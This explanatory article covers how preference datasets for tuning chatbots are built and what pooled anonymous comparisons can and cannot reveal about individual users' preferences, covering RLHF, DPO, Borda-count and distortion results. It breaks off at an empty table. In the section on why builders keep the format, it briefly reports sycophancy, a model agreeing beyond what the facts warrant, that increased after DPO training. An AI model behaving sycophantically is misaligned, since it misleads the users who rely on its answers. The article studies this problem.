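# Limits of single-turn preference datasets and why they miss what individual users want

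## How ranked-response datasets are made and what they record

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two or more candidate responses and a judgement of which response is better. Companies and academic groups use these datasets to tune chatbots. The judgement comes either from an annotator, usually a paid contractor, or from an AI rater, a language model that does the same job. Most judgements are single-turn comparisons, in which the annotator picks among replies to one message before anyone sees how the conversation continues.

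Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places preference tuning between two other stages of training. The model first learns to imitate example answers, and after preference tuning it practises on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning handles what the other stages don't, largely style and qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. Lambert argues that it works because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

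### From a prompt to a trained model

The classic method for making ranked-response datasets is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

1. Collect prompts. OpenAI took messages that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and contractors wrote some more. About 33,000 prompts went into the comparison data.
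2. Sample candidate responses. A language model, usually an earlier version of the one in training, answers each prompt several times.
3. Rank them. One of about 40 contractors saw between four and nine answers and put them in order.
4. Split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Each pair becomes a record with a preferred response and a rejected one.
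5. Train on the pairs, either through a reward model or directly.

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the team had to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

Both ways of using the pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning choices into scores. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a utility u(x, y), a number for how much the person judging values it, and that only the difference in utility affects the choice:

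$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the person chooses the response with higher utility. If two responses differ by one unit of utility, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3. When β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this version and gives each user a separate utility function. Ordinary training pipelines use one function for everybody and absorb β into its scale.

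That shared function is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

D is the dataset, y_w the preferred response ("w" for winner), y_l the rejected one, r_φ the reward model with weights φ, and 𝔼 an average over records. The loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a pair doesn't record whether both replies were excellent or both useless.

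In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to response y given prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, KL measures how much the two models' response distributions differ, and λ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

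Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model takes the starting copy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/λ), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn that solution around to express the reward through the model itself: r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

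$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

(Rafailov and colleagues write β for the λ used here, and their β is not the inverse temperature.) At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with λ = 0.1. Neither loss includes the identity of the person who chose.

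### How the format took shape

For InstructGPT, contractors chose between responses to customers' prompts by trying to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", so the two might have had different things in mind. OpenAI had customer identifiers, which the team used to cap each customer at 200 prompts and to keep customers in the test set out of the training set, but the reward model took in only the prompt and response.

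In Anthropic's dataset, published the following month, the same workers wrote the prompts and compared the replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from it. For the harmlessness data, workers instead tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained roughly 118,000. Workers used their own judgment of what was helpful, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The pool of workers was also narrow, with around 20 of them accounting for some 80% of the data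 at one point. Still, the workers were judging replies to their own requests, so they knew what they had wanted. The data doesn't show how a conversation would have gone after the rejected reply, because workers continued only from the one they picked.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote out its reasons. This produced about 340,000 pairs of answers. They chose an AI rater because human feedback is too slow and expensive for open-source groups, and because they expected AI feedback to improve as the raters did.

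Chatbot Arena, a public website that began collecting votes in April 2023, relied on volunteers instead. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and may keep chatting before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four buttons that let the visitor pick either model, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its purpose is to rank models, which it does by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per person, which is very little evidence of anyone's tastes. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the total had passed 3 million votes by April 2025.

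What the leading companies do now is mostly hidden. Lambert writes that nobody outside knows their balance of human and AI preference data, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Open recipes show more, and people have little part in them. *Tulu 3* (2024) built its pairs by comparing its own model's answers with those of other models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, goes a step further. For its reasoning model the team made 200,000 DPO pairs by giving each prompt to two models from the same family, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and labelling the bigger model's answer as preferred. No person or AI rater compared the two. (The aim was better reasoning, so it would be unfair to fault these pairs for missing human taste.)

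The ordinary chat version of the same model used a wider mix of data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 strong-versus-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs (about 4% of the total). Even the multi-turn conversations were synthetic or came from a model talking to itself.

The HelpSteer datasets from the chip company Nvidia still use human annotators. For the 2025 edition, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people compared the two responses in each sample on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

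### What one record holds

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message: "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Ruth is standing at the sink with the pot in her hand and wants a short answer. Omar is planning a week of lunches and wants a full one. The chatbot has two replies to offer. If Ruth does the choosing, the record looks like this:

- **Prompt:** "Can I freeze cooked rice?"
- **Preferred response:** a two-line yes.
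- **Rejected response:** a full page on cooling, storing and reheating.

Omar's record contains the same three texts with the last two swapped. A reward model trained on only these two records does best by giving both replies the same score, as if neither person had a preference. Aiyer and Shao use much the same example, and note that a single Bradley-Terry fit treats such differences as noise around a ranking that everyone shares. If a contractor labels the message instead, the dataset has one record, which reflects the contractor's guess about a stranger's preference.

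He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, divide a preference dataset into three components: instructions, response pairs and annotations. The person asking is not one of them. A user identifier would at least let a trainer group Ruth's choices together and notice that she tends to pick the short reply. Projects often have something of the kind to hand. OpenAI had customer IDs, and Chiang and colleagues worked with IP addresses to look for suspicious voters. It just doesn't reach the training loss. (PRISM and Community Alignment, two newer datasets, do record which annotator made each choice.)

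Other information is lost between collection and training. Anthropic's interface let workers rate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, which removed both ties and strength of preference. Nvidia's release includes samples with an average judgement of zero, but the team left them out when training its reward models. GPT-4 wrote reasons for the judgements in UltraFeedback, and people wrote them for HelpSteer3, but a loss that compares two numbers cannot use them.

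Filtering can also remove disagreement from a dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best on each sample. If those three still lay more than two points apart, they dropped the sample because the task was probably too subjective or annotators had overlooked something. With Ruth, Omar and one other person as its annotators, the rice question could easily have been dropped.

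Plenty of datasets are described as multi-turn and have prompts containing several messages, but in many of them the annotator judges only the last reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how such conversations are usually converted for training. In a conversation x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_H, y_H, where each x is a user's message, each y is a reply, and H is the number of turns, the trainer treats everything up to and including x_H as a fixed prompt and optimises only y_H. Rafailov and colleagues handled Anthropic's conversations this way when they tested DPO. The model is therefore trained on histories that some other model helped to write, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies.

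HelpSteer3's conversations began as real exchanges with ChatGPT. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, Nvidia's team had other models rewrite its earlier replies. Any follow-up message from the user therefore responds to ChatGPT's original reply, but the annotators saw only the rewritten one.

### Why builders keep to it

Money is the plainest reason for collecting rankings of responses to single prompts. Lambert estimates that a serious round of human data collection costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, with contracts, written instructions and weekly deliveries to manage. At that price, the format is attractive because one person's ranking of responses to one prompt can yield up to 36 training pairs. Following a user through a whole conversation, or asking the same user to come back the next week, yields fewer labels for the same money.

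Comparability matters nearly as much. One person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because a crowd of strangers will not hold to a common grading standard, but each of them can say which of two answers is better. A fixed prompt with fixed replies also lets several annotators judge the same item, so a project can check its labels. Two live conversations that have diverged don't allow such a direct comparison.

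There is less evidence that privacy is a motive for leaving out lasting user identifiers. OpenAI removed personally identifiable information from the text of its training prompts so that its models would not learn sensitive details about customers. An identifier that links one person's questions over months would presumably raise a bigger privacy concern, and a builder with no plan to personalise the model has little reason to accept that risk.

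A subtler argument for having different people write prompts and judge replies concerns sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement beyond what the facts warrant. People who judge replies to their own messages may reward the reply that sides with them, while a stranger has less at stake. Lambert credits the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether the prompt writer and the annotator should be different people, and treats it as unsettled. A live conversation cannot continue while somebody else decides which reply the user gets, so Lambert concludes that separating the roles makes multi-turn collection impractical. Separation also does not seem to be enough on its own to prevent sycophancy. No prompt writer judged the replies to their own prompt in Olmo 3's preference data, yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*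 reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage.

Ranked-response datasets do capture at least the preferences people share. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of contractors and tested them on a group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% for the groups used in training and 69.6% for the group left out. The drop should have been larger if tastes differed widely, although all the contractors were hired through the same two channels and worked on the same kind of task. Adding more context has not clearly improved results. When He and colleagues added multi-turn prompts to their training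 data, performance improved on the second-turn questions of one chat benchmark, but the gain did not carry over to the rest.

There are three objections to this record. The first is that the data leave out the individual, so Ruth and Omar become a single average user whom neither resembles. The second is that the data leave out the later conversation, in which Omar might have had to ask three more questions to learn what the long reply would have told him immediately. The third is that the data include only replies that a model happened to produce. Ruth and Omar might both have preferred a two-line answer that offered the details on request, but no ranking could have put it first if nobody sampled it.

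## Mathematical results on what anonymous comparisons can reveal

For some purposes, a big enough dataset makes up for not knowing who chose what, but for others no amount of data is enough. Since 2023, several groups of theorists have worked out which purposes are which by asking what a trainer could learn from unlimited anonymous votes.

### One split, three explanations

Suppose thousands of people each vote once on the two replies to the rice question, and the vote comes out 50/50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such a split can mean. In their model every annotator has a stable type z, which stands for anything lasting about that person, such as tastes, values or a habitual reading of the instructions. Faced with replies A and B, an annotator prefers A (which counts as +1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0). For each type,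 m(z) is the average of those answers and a(z) is the probability of having no preference. Three numbers then describe how the population sees the pair:

- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m(z) over the population. It runs from −1, when everyone always prefers B, to 1, when everyone always prefers A.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(z) between people. It is 0 when everyone has the same leaning and 1 when half the population always prefers A and the other half always prefers B.
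- α is the mean of a(z), the share of answers with no strict preference. It lumps together ties, refusals and pairs that a person finds impossible to compare.

Many interfaces make people choose anyway. Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no preference tosses a fair coin, so A wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes. Neither τ nor α appears in that expression. Unlimited votes therefore fix μ exactly and leave the other two anywhere within these limits:

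$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

Both limits hold because someone who has no preference a fraction a(z) of the time can't have an average answer further from zero than 1 − a(z). Averaging over the population gives the first limit. The second follows because the square of a number between −1 and 1 is never bigger than its absolute value, so the mean of m(z)², which equals τ + μ², is also at most 1 − α. Every point inside the limits corresponds to some possible population, so collecting more votes of the same kind can't narrow them.

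A 50/50 split gives μ = 0, which fits three very different extremes. Everyone might waver, with each person picking the short reply half the time (τ = 0, α = 0). There might be two fixed camps, with half the population always choosing like Ruth and half like Omar (τ = 1, α = 0). Or nobody might have a preference, and every vote is a coin toss (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer would want to average out the wavering in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask people what they need in the third. But any test that uses only the votes to tell two of these cases apart will have at least a 50% chance of error in at least one of them. Even if A wins 70/30, so that μ = 0.4, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

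### Asking twice, and letting people abstain

Asking each person the same question twice is enough to identify τ. The two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, are each +1 or −1. A camp member's answers always match, while a waverer's match only by chance. If the two answers are independent given the person's type, the average of Y₁Y₂ across people is the mean of m(z)², which equals μ² + τ. Pooled votes give μ, so subtracting μ² leaves τ.

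The same result has a handier form as a gap between two rates of disagreement. Two strangers disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and people disagree with their own earlier answer with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{strangers}} - D_{\text{self}})$$

If strangers disagree 40% of the time and people disagree with themselves 15% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. The 40% also implies that μ² = 0.2, so the more popular reply gets about 72% of the votes. A single vote has a variance of 1 − μ² = 0.8, so lasting differences between people account for five eighths of the variation. The rest comes from people wavering or not caring, in unknown proportions, although by the limits above, α is now at most 0.3.

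An abstain button measures α directly as the share of people who press it, and μ as the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. It doesn't measure τ, because an even split among the people who do choose could come from waverers or from opposing camps. Measuring all three requires both the repeats and the button.

This is exact in theory but less reliable with real people. People who remember their first answer, or want to seem consistent, tend to repeat it, which makes τ look bigger than it is. Someone with no preference who always clicks the longer reply gives the same answers as someone who likes long replies. τ also includes every stable difference between annotators, so two who read the guidelines differently will raise it even if they want the same things from a chatbot.

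The amount of data is also a problem. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, and their main test had 512 anonymous votes on each pair plus up to 64 repeats. HelpSteer3 has three to five votes per pair, which is a lot for the field. Averages are easier to estimate. The gap formula holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over many pairs. A project whose pairs already have several annotators could estimate its average τ by asking some of them to redo a few hundred comparisons.

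### How a majority can outvote a larger benefit

The one number that pooled votes do pin down, μ, can still point away from the reply that does people the most good. Suppose that users choose by the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, and that utilities run from 0 to 1. Sixty per cent of users prefer B, by 0.2. The other 40% prefer A, by 0.8. On average A is better by

0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20.

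A's share of the votes, however, is

0.4 × σ(8) + 0.6 × σ(−2) ≈ 0.4 × 0.9997 + 0.6 × 0.119 ≈ 0.47.

A loses because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 0.8 is four times as strong as one of 0.2, but it only raises the chance of voting for the preferred reply from 88% to nearly 100%. Aiyer and Shao generalise this using L, the difference in utility between the two replies for a random user. Votes show whether the average of σ(βL) is above one half, whereas the better reply depends on the average of L. Because σ is curved, the two averages can favour different replies.

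Oddly, votes would carry more information about how strong people's preferences are if voters were more careless. With β = 1, the same population gives A about 55% of the votes, because people with a mild preference often vote against it and people with a strong one do so less often. As β grows, this difference disappears and A's share falls towards 40%, the proportion of people who prefer A.

More voters wouldn't help either. A second population in which everyone is alike and prefers B by about 0.011 would also give A 47% of the votes. A is better on average in the first population and B is better for everyone in the second, but the records look identical, so no method can get both right. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with at least two replies and two types of user, no method can reliably learn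 the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The proof covers any continuous rule that turns differences in utility into chances of being chosen, not just the Bradley-Terry model.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

If training on pooled votes doesn't recover average utility, it must be recovering something else. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found out what. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they were following. When there is hidden context, they prove, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of randomly drawn pairs puts the replies in order of their Borda count:

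$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of candidate responses and P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a random voter prefers a to b. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Most users gain a little, but the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

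Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the fitted scores rank the replies in the wrong order even though the majority favours the better reply in every pair. This can happen because a Borda count also depends on how each reply fares against all the others.

That makes the choice of candidate responses matter in a way it shouldn't. Shirali and colleagues, who extend the Borda result to DPO, give an example with two equally common types of user and three replies. One type values the replies at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply is best on average. DPO favours the second reply over the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but favours the first when the third makes up 4%. This reversal happens even with infinite data and no change in anyone's preferences.

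Another of their examples resembles Ruth and Omar's problem. Users fall into three equal groups. One loves long summaries (4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), one loves short ones (the reverse), and one mildly favours medium ones (1 for medium, 0 for the others). Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths, so they have the highest Borda count, and DPO favours them even though no group strongly wants them.

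To estimate how often the mix of sampled options can change a Borda ranking outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. A different mix could change the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. Survey options aren't chatbot replies, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most rankings are stable and a sizeable minority aren't.

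Hidden context can also be something other than a difference between people, such as the goal behind a label. When a reward model is trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's dataset, its input doesn't include which goal applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a model on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. It scored the harmful response higher about 25% of the time, compared with less than 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone, though that second model was useless for judging helpfulness.

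They propose having the reward model predict a spread of scores for each response, then judging the response by the bottom of that spread. In one version, this cut the 25% to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This result is compatible with Saravanan and colleagues' proof that anonymous data lack the information the method appears to extract. Their theorem concerns one pair at a time and assumes nothing about people's utilities, whereas this method assumes a form for the spread and uses patterns across many pairs.

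### Distortion: how bad the worst case gets

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost this way. Its measure, distortion, is the average utility of the best possible single model divided by the average utility of the model that training actually produces, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means the trained model does as well as the best one, and a distortion of 5 means users might get a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

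If each user provides only one comparison, no method whatsoever can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many candidate responses. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special reply at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values the special reply at 0 and everything else at some tiny amount. With β = 10, let that tiny amount be 0.01 and let the minority be about one person in 21. The minority's near-certain votes for the special reply then exactly balance the majority's slight lean against it, and every pair of replies splits 50/50. The special reply has an average utility of 0.048 and each of the others has 0.0095, a fivefold difference, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it. A trainer can only guess.

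*Nash learning from human feedback* is a training method that looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, without using a reward model's scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit above, so no method can do better in the worst case. RLHF is worse. Even with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the limit, and the best upper bound they could prove is the square of the limit. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

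| β | Chance of choosing a reply one values more by 0.2 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven ceiling for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. The proof uses an example with three replies, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, which most people like best, but the starting model almost never writes c. A tiny minority loves b, and everyone else slightly prefers a to b. Because a and b are rarely compared with each other, the reward model learns mainly how each does against c, and b does a little better there because of the minority who love it. The penalty keeps the trained model away from c, so it favors b over a, even though the average utility of a is far higher. If the two replies in a pair aren't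 drawn independently, the distortion can have no upper limit.

That exponential result depends on the annotators seeing a very different mix of replies from the one the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two mixes match. InstructGPT's candidates came largely from earlier versions of the model in training, so the two mixes were probably similar. UltraFeedback's came from a pool of 17 models, so a developer who trains some other model on them can be less confident of that similarity.

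### How many repeats are enough

The fivefold loss above assumes a single comparison per user. With two or more, Gölz and colleagues can no longer rule out every method, because one might find the special reply from patterns within each person's votes. In October 2026, Aiyer and Shao worked out how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank two options by average utility, given any number of users. They assume that each sampled user judges the same two options for the same task d times, and calculate how large d must be.

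The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their votes, cap it at the largest possible value and average over people. This takes more repeats per person than necessary. If someone's true difference is at the cap, the estimate can fall below it but not above it. With d repeats per person, the average is then off by an amount proportional to 1/√d, and adding users doesn't reduce the error. Detecting an average difference of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² repeats per person.

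A better method uses a series. If a person picks A with probability p, their utility difference is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term pᵏ is the chance that A wins k times in a row, which a trainer can estimate from k votes without knowing p. With d votes per person, the trainer can estimate the first d terms. The error from dropping the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of votes per person only has to grow like log(1/ε). In the 60/40 population with β = 10, an estimate from the first seven terms still favours B on average, but adding the eighth term makes it favour A.

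Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. The probability of any sequence of d votes is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so d votes per person reveal only the first d moments of p across the population (its mean, its spread and so on). They construct two populations that share those moments but have opposite average preferences. However, the average number of comparisons per person can be much lower than the maximum. One of their methods draws a random, usually small, number of repeats for each person and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In their simulations, this method used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person.

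Answering the same question eight times in a row would be tedious, and a person who remembers their first answer isn't providing independent evidence by the eighth. Existing data is also of little use here, since Chatbot Arena collected fewer than three votes per user and these were not systematic repeats of one comparison. Linking just two labels from the same person is less demanding, and Shirali and colleagues show that it lets a trainer estimate how much users differ and partly correct the DPO loss for those differences.

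### When pooled votes are good enough

For each pair of replies in the data, pooled comparisons correctly estimate the probability that a random member of the annotator pool prefers one to the other. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine what a Bradley-Terry fit does with these probabilities. If some set of scores can reproduce them all, the fit recovers them exactly. Otherwise, it finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often, so the result depends heavily on the mix of sampled replies.

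One way to guarantee an exact match is to draw the preferred reply from one source and the rejected reply from another, independently. Olmo 3's pairs, in which a large model's answer is always preferred to a small model's, roughly fit this description. The score learned from such data is the logarithm of the ratio between the large model's probability of writing a given reply and the small model's, which is well defined but doesn't depend on any person's taste.

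There are also populations for which pooled votes do rank replies by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training gets the order right if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, need only symmetry, meaning roughly that for every user who values a reply 0.3 more than average there is another who values it 0.3 less. The majority's choice is then always the reply with the higher average utility. (The 60/40 population isn't symmetric. Relative to the average, 40% of its users lean towards A by an extra 0.6 and 60% lean the other way by 0.4.)

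Symmetry alone doesn't fix the usual loss, which in effect gives least weight to the users whose choices are most predictable. Aouad and colleagues replace it with one that counts the comparisons the scores get wrong. They tested it on 200 simulated users, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the users' preferences between pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The results differed from the population's true average preference on about 12% of pairs with standard training and about 8% with the new loss. The new loss also did better than a method that kept track of who had made each choice and sorted users into two, three or five segments.

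This is the best argument that anonymous data is enough, at least for ranking replies by their average value. Its weakness is that a language model simulated all the users. On average, two simulated users differed by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to pick a given reply, and real people may well differ more.

Still, 12% is far from a fivefold loss, and a similar test by Shirali and colleagues also found nothing close to one. They simulated three types of user who wanted different lengths of text and trained a reward model on the pooled labels. Its ranking matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% when every pair had labels from every type. The distortion bounds describe populations designed to make every vote uninformative, so they are better read as limits on what a method can guarantee than as forecasts of its performance.

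The Bradley-Terry assumption is questioned too rarely. The distortion and repeat-comparison bounds assume that everyone has the same β, and Aiyer and Shao assume that the trainer knows it. But a person's choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. A careful voter with a mild preference and a careless voter with a strong one can therefore produce the same pattern of votes, however many times they repeat the comparison. Averaging utilities across people requires a reason from outside the data to think that one person's 0.8 is four times another person's 0.2. The results of Saravanan, Pukdee and their colleagues avoid this problem because they concern only probabilities of choice.

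It isn't obvious that average utility is the right goal, either. B's win in the 60/40 example is a mistake only if how strongly people feel should count, and a developer could defend the result on the principle of one person, one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who gave the example of the student who needs the Pell Grant, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." Shirali and colleagues favour the average but call the choice of how to combine people's preferences a social and policy question.

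### The average user and the actual one

Even a flawless estimate of average utility only identifies the best reply to give if everyone must get the same one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different reply at 1 and the other at 0. A model that treats all users alike delivers an average utility of 0.5, however well it is trained, whereas a model that is given the user's type delivers 1. Gölz and colleagues compare training methods with the best model that treats all users alike, so the model that delivers 0.5 is perfect by their measure.

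In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues showed that knowing which groups a user belongs to can reduce distortion, even when each user provides only one comparison. Their method uses this information both in training and when the finished system answers. Their algorithm matches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. When the members of a group share a favourite reply, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the worst case is no better than without this information.

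They tried this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison and grouping people by such things as age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 on average, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning chose one policy for everybody. Serving coffees at random scored 1.12, so for the worst-off group, learning what the whole population liked was worse than learning nothing. (The researchers picked the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and coffee is not conversation.)

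The gap formula also shows how much a system could gain by treating people as individuals. If strangers disagree 40% of the time and people disagree with themselves 15% of the time, giving everyone the more popular reply matches the user's own choice about 72% of the time. Giving each person the reply they usually prefer would match it 85% to 92% of the time, depending on how people's leanings are distributed. A developer can measure that gain by repeating questions to a sample of annotators, who don't need to be users of the product. But to achieve it, the system needs information about which reply the current user tends to prefer. A model trained on anonymous records can infer this only when the prompt reveals it, as Omar's would if he mentioned the week of lunches.

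## Why annotators disagree about the same pair of responses

A split vote doesn't show why annotators disagreed, but a researcher can read the two replies and look for a reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets with several judgements per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four people from a pool of 189 annotators. HelpSteer2, the forerunner of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair scoring each reply separately from 1 to 5. Nvidia at first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 and left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored those pairs and released the individual judgements, a practice that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends for preference data generally.

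A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

### What people split over

The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten types, grouped into four classes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

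| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
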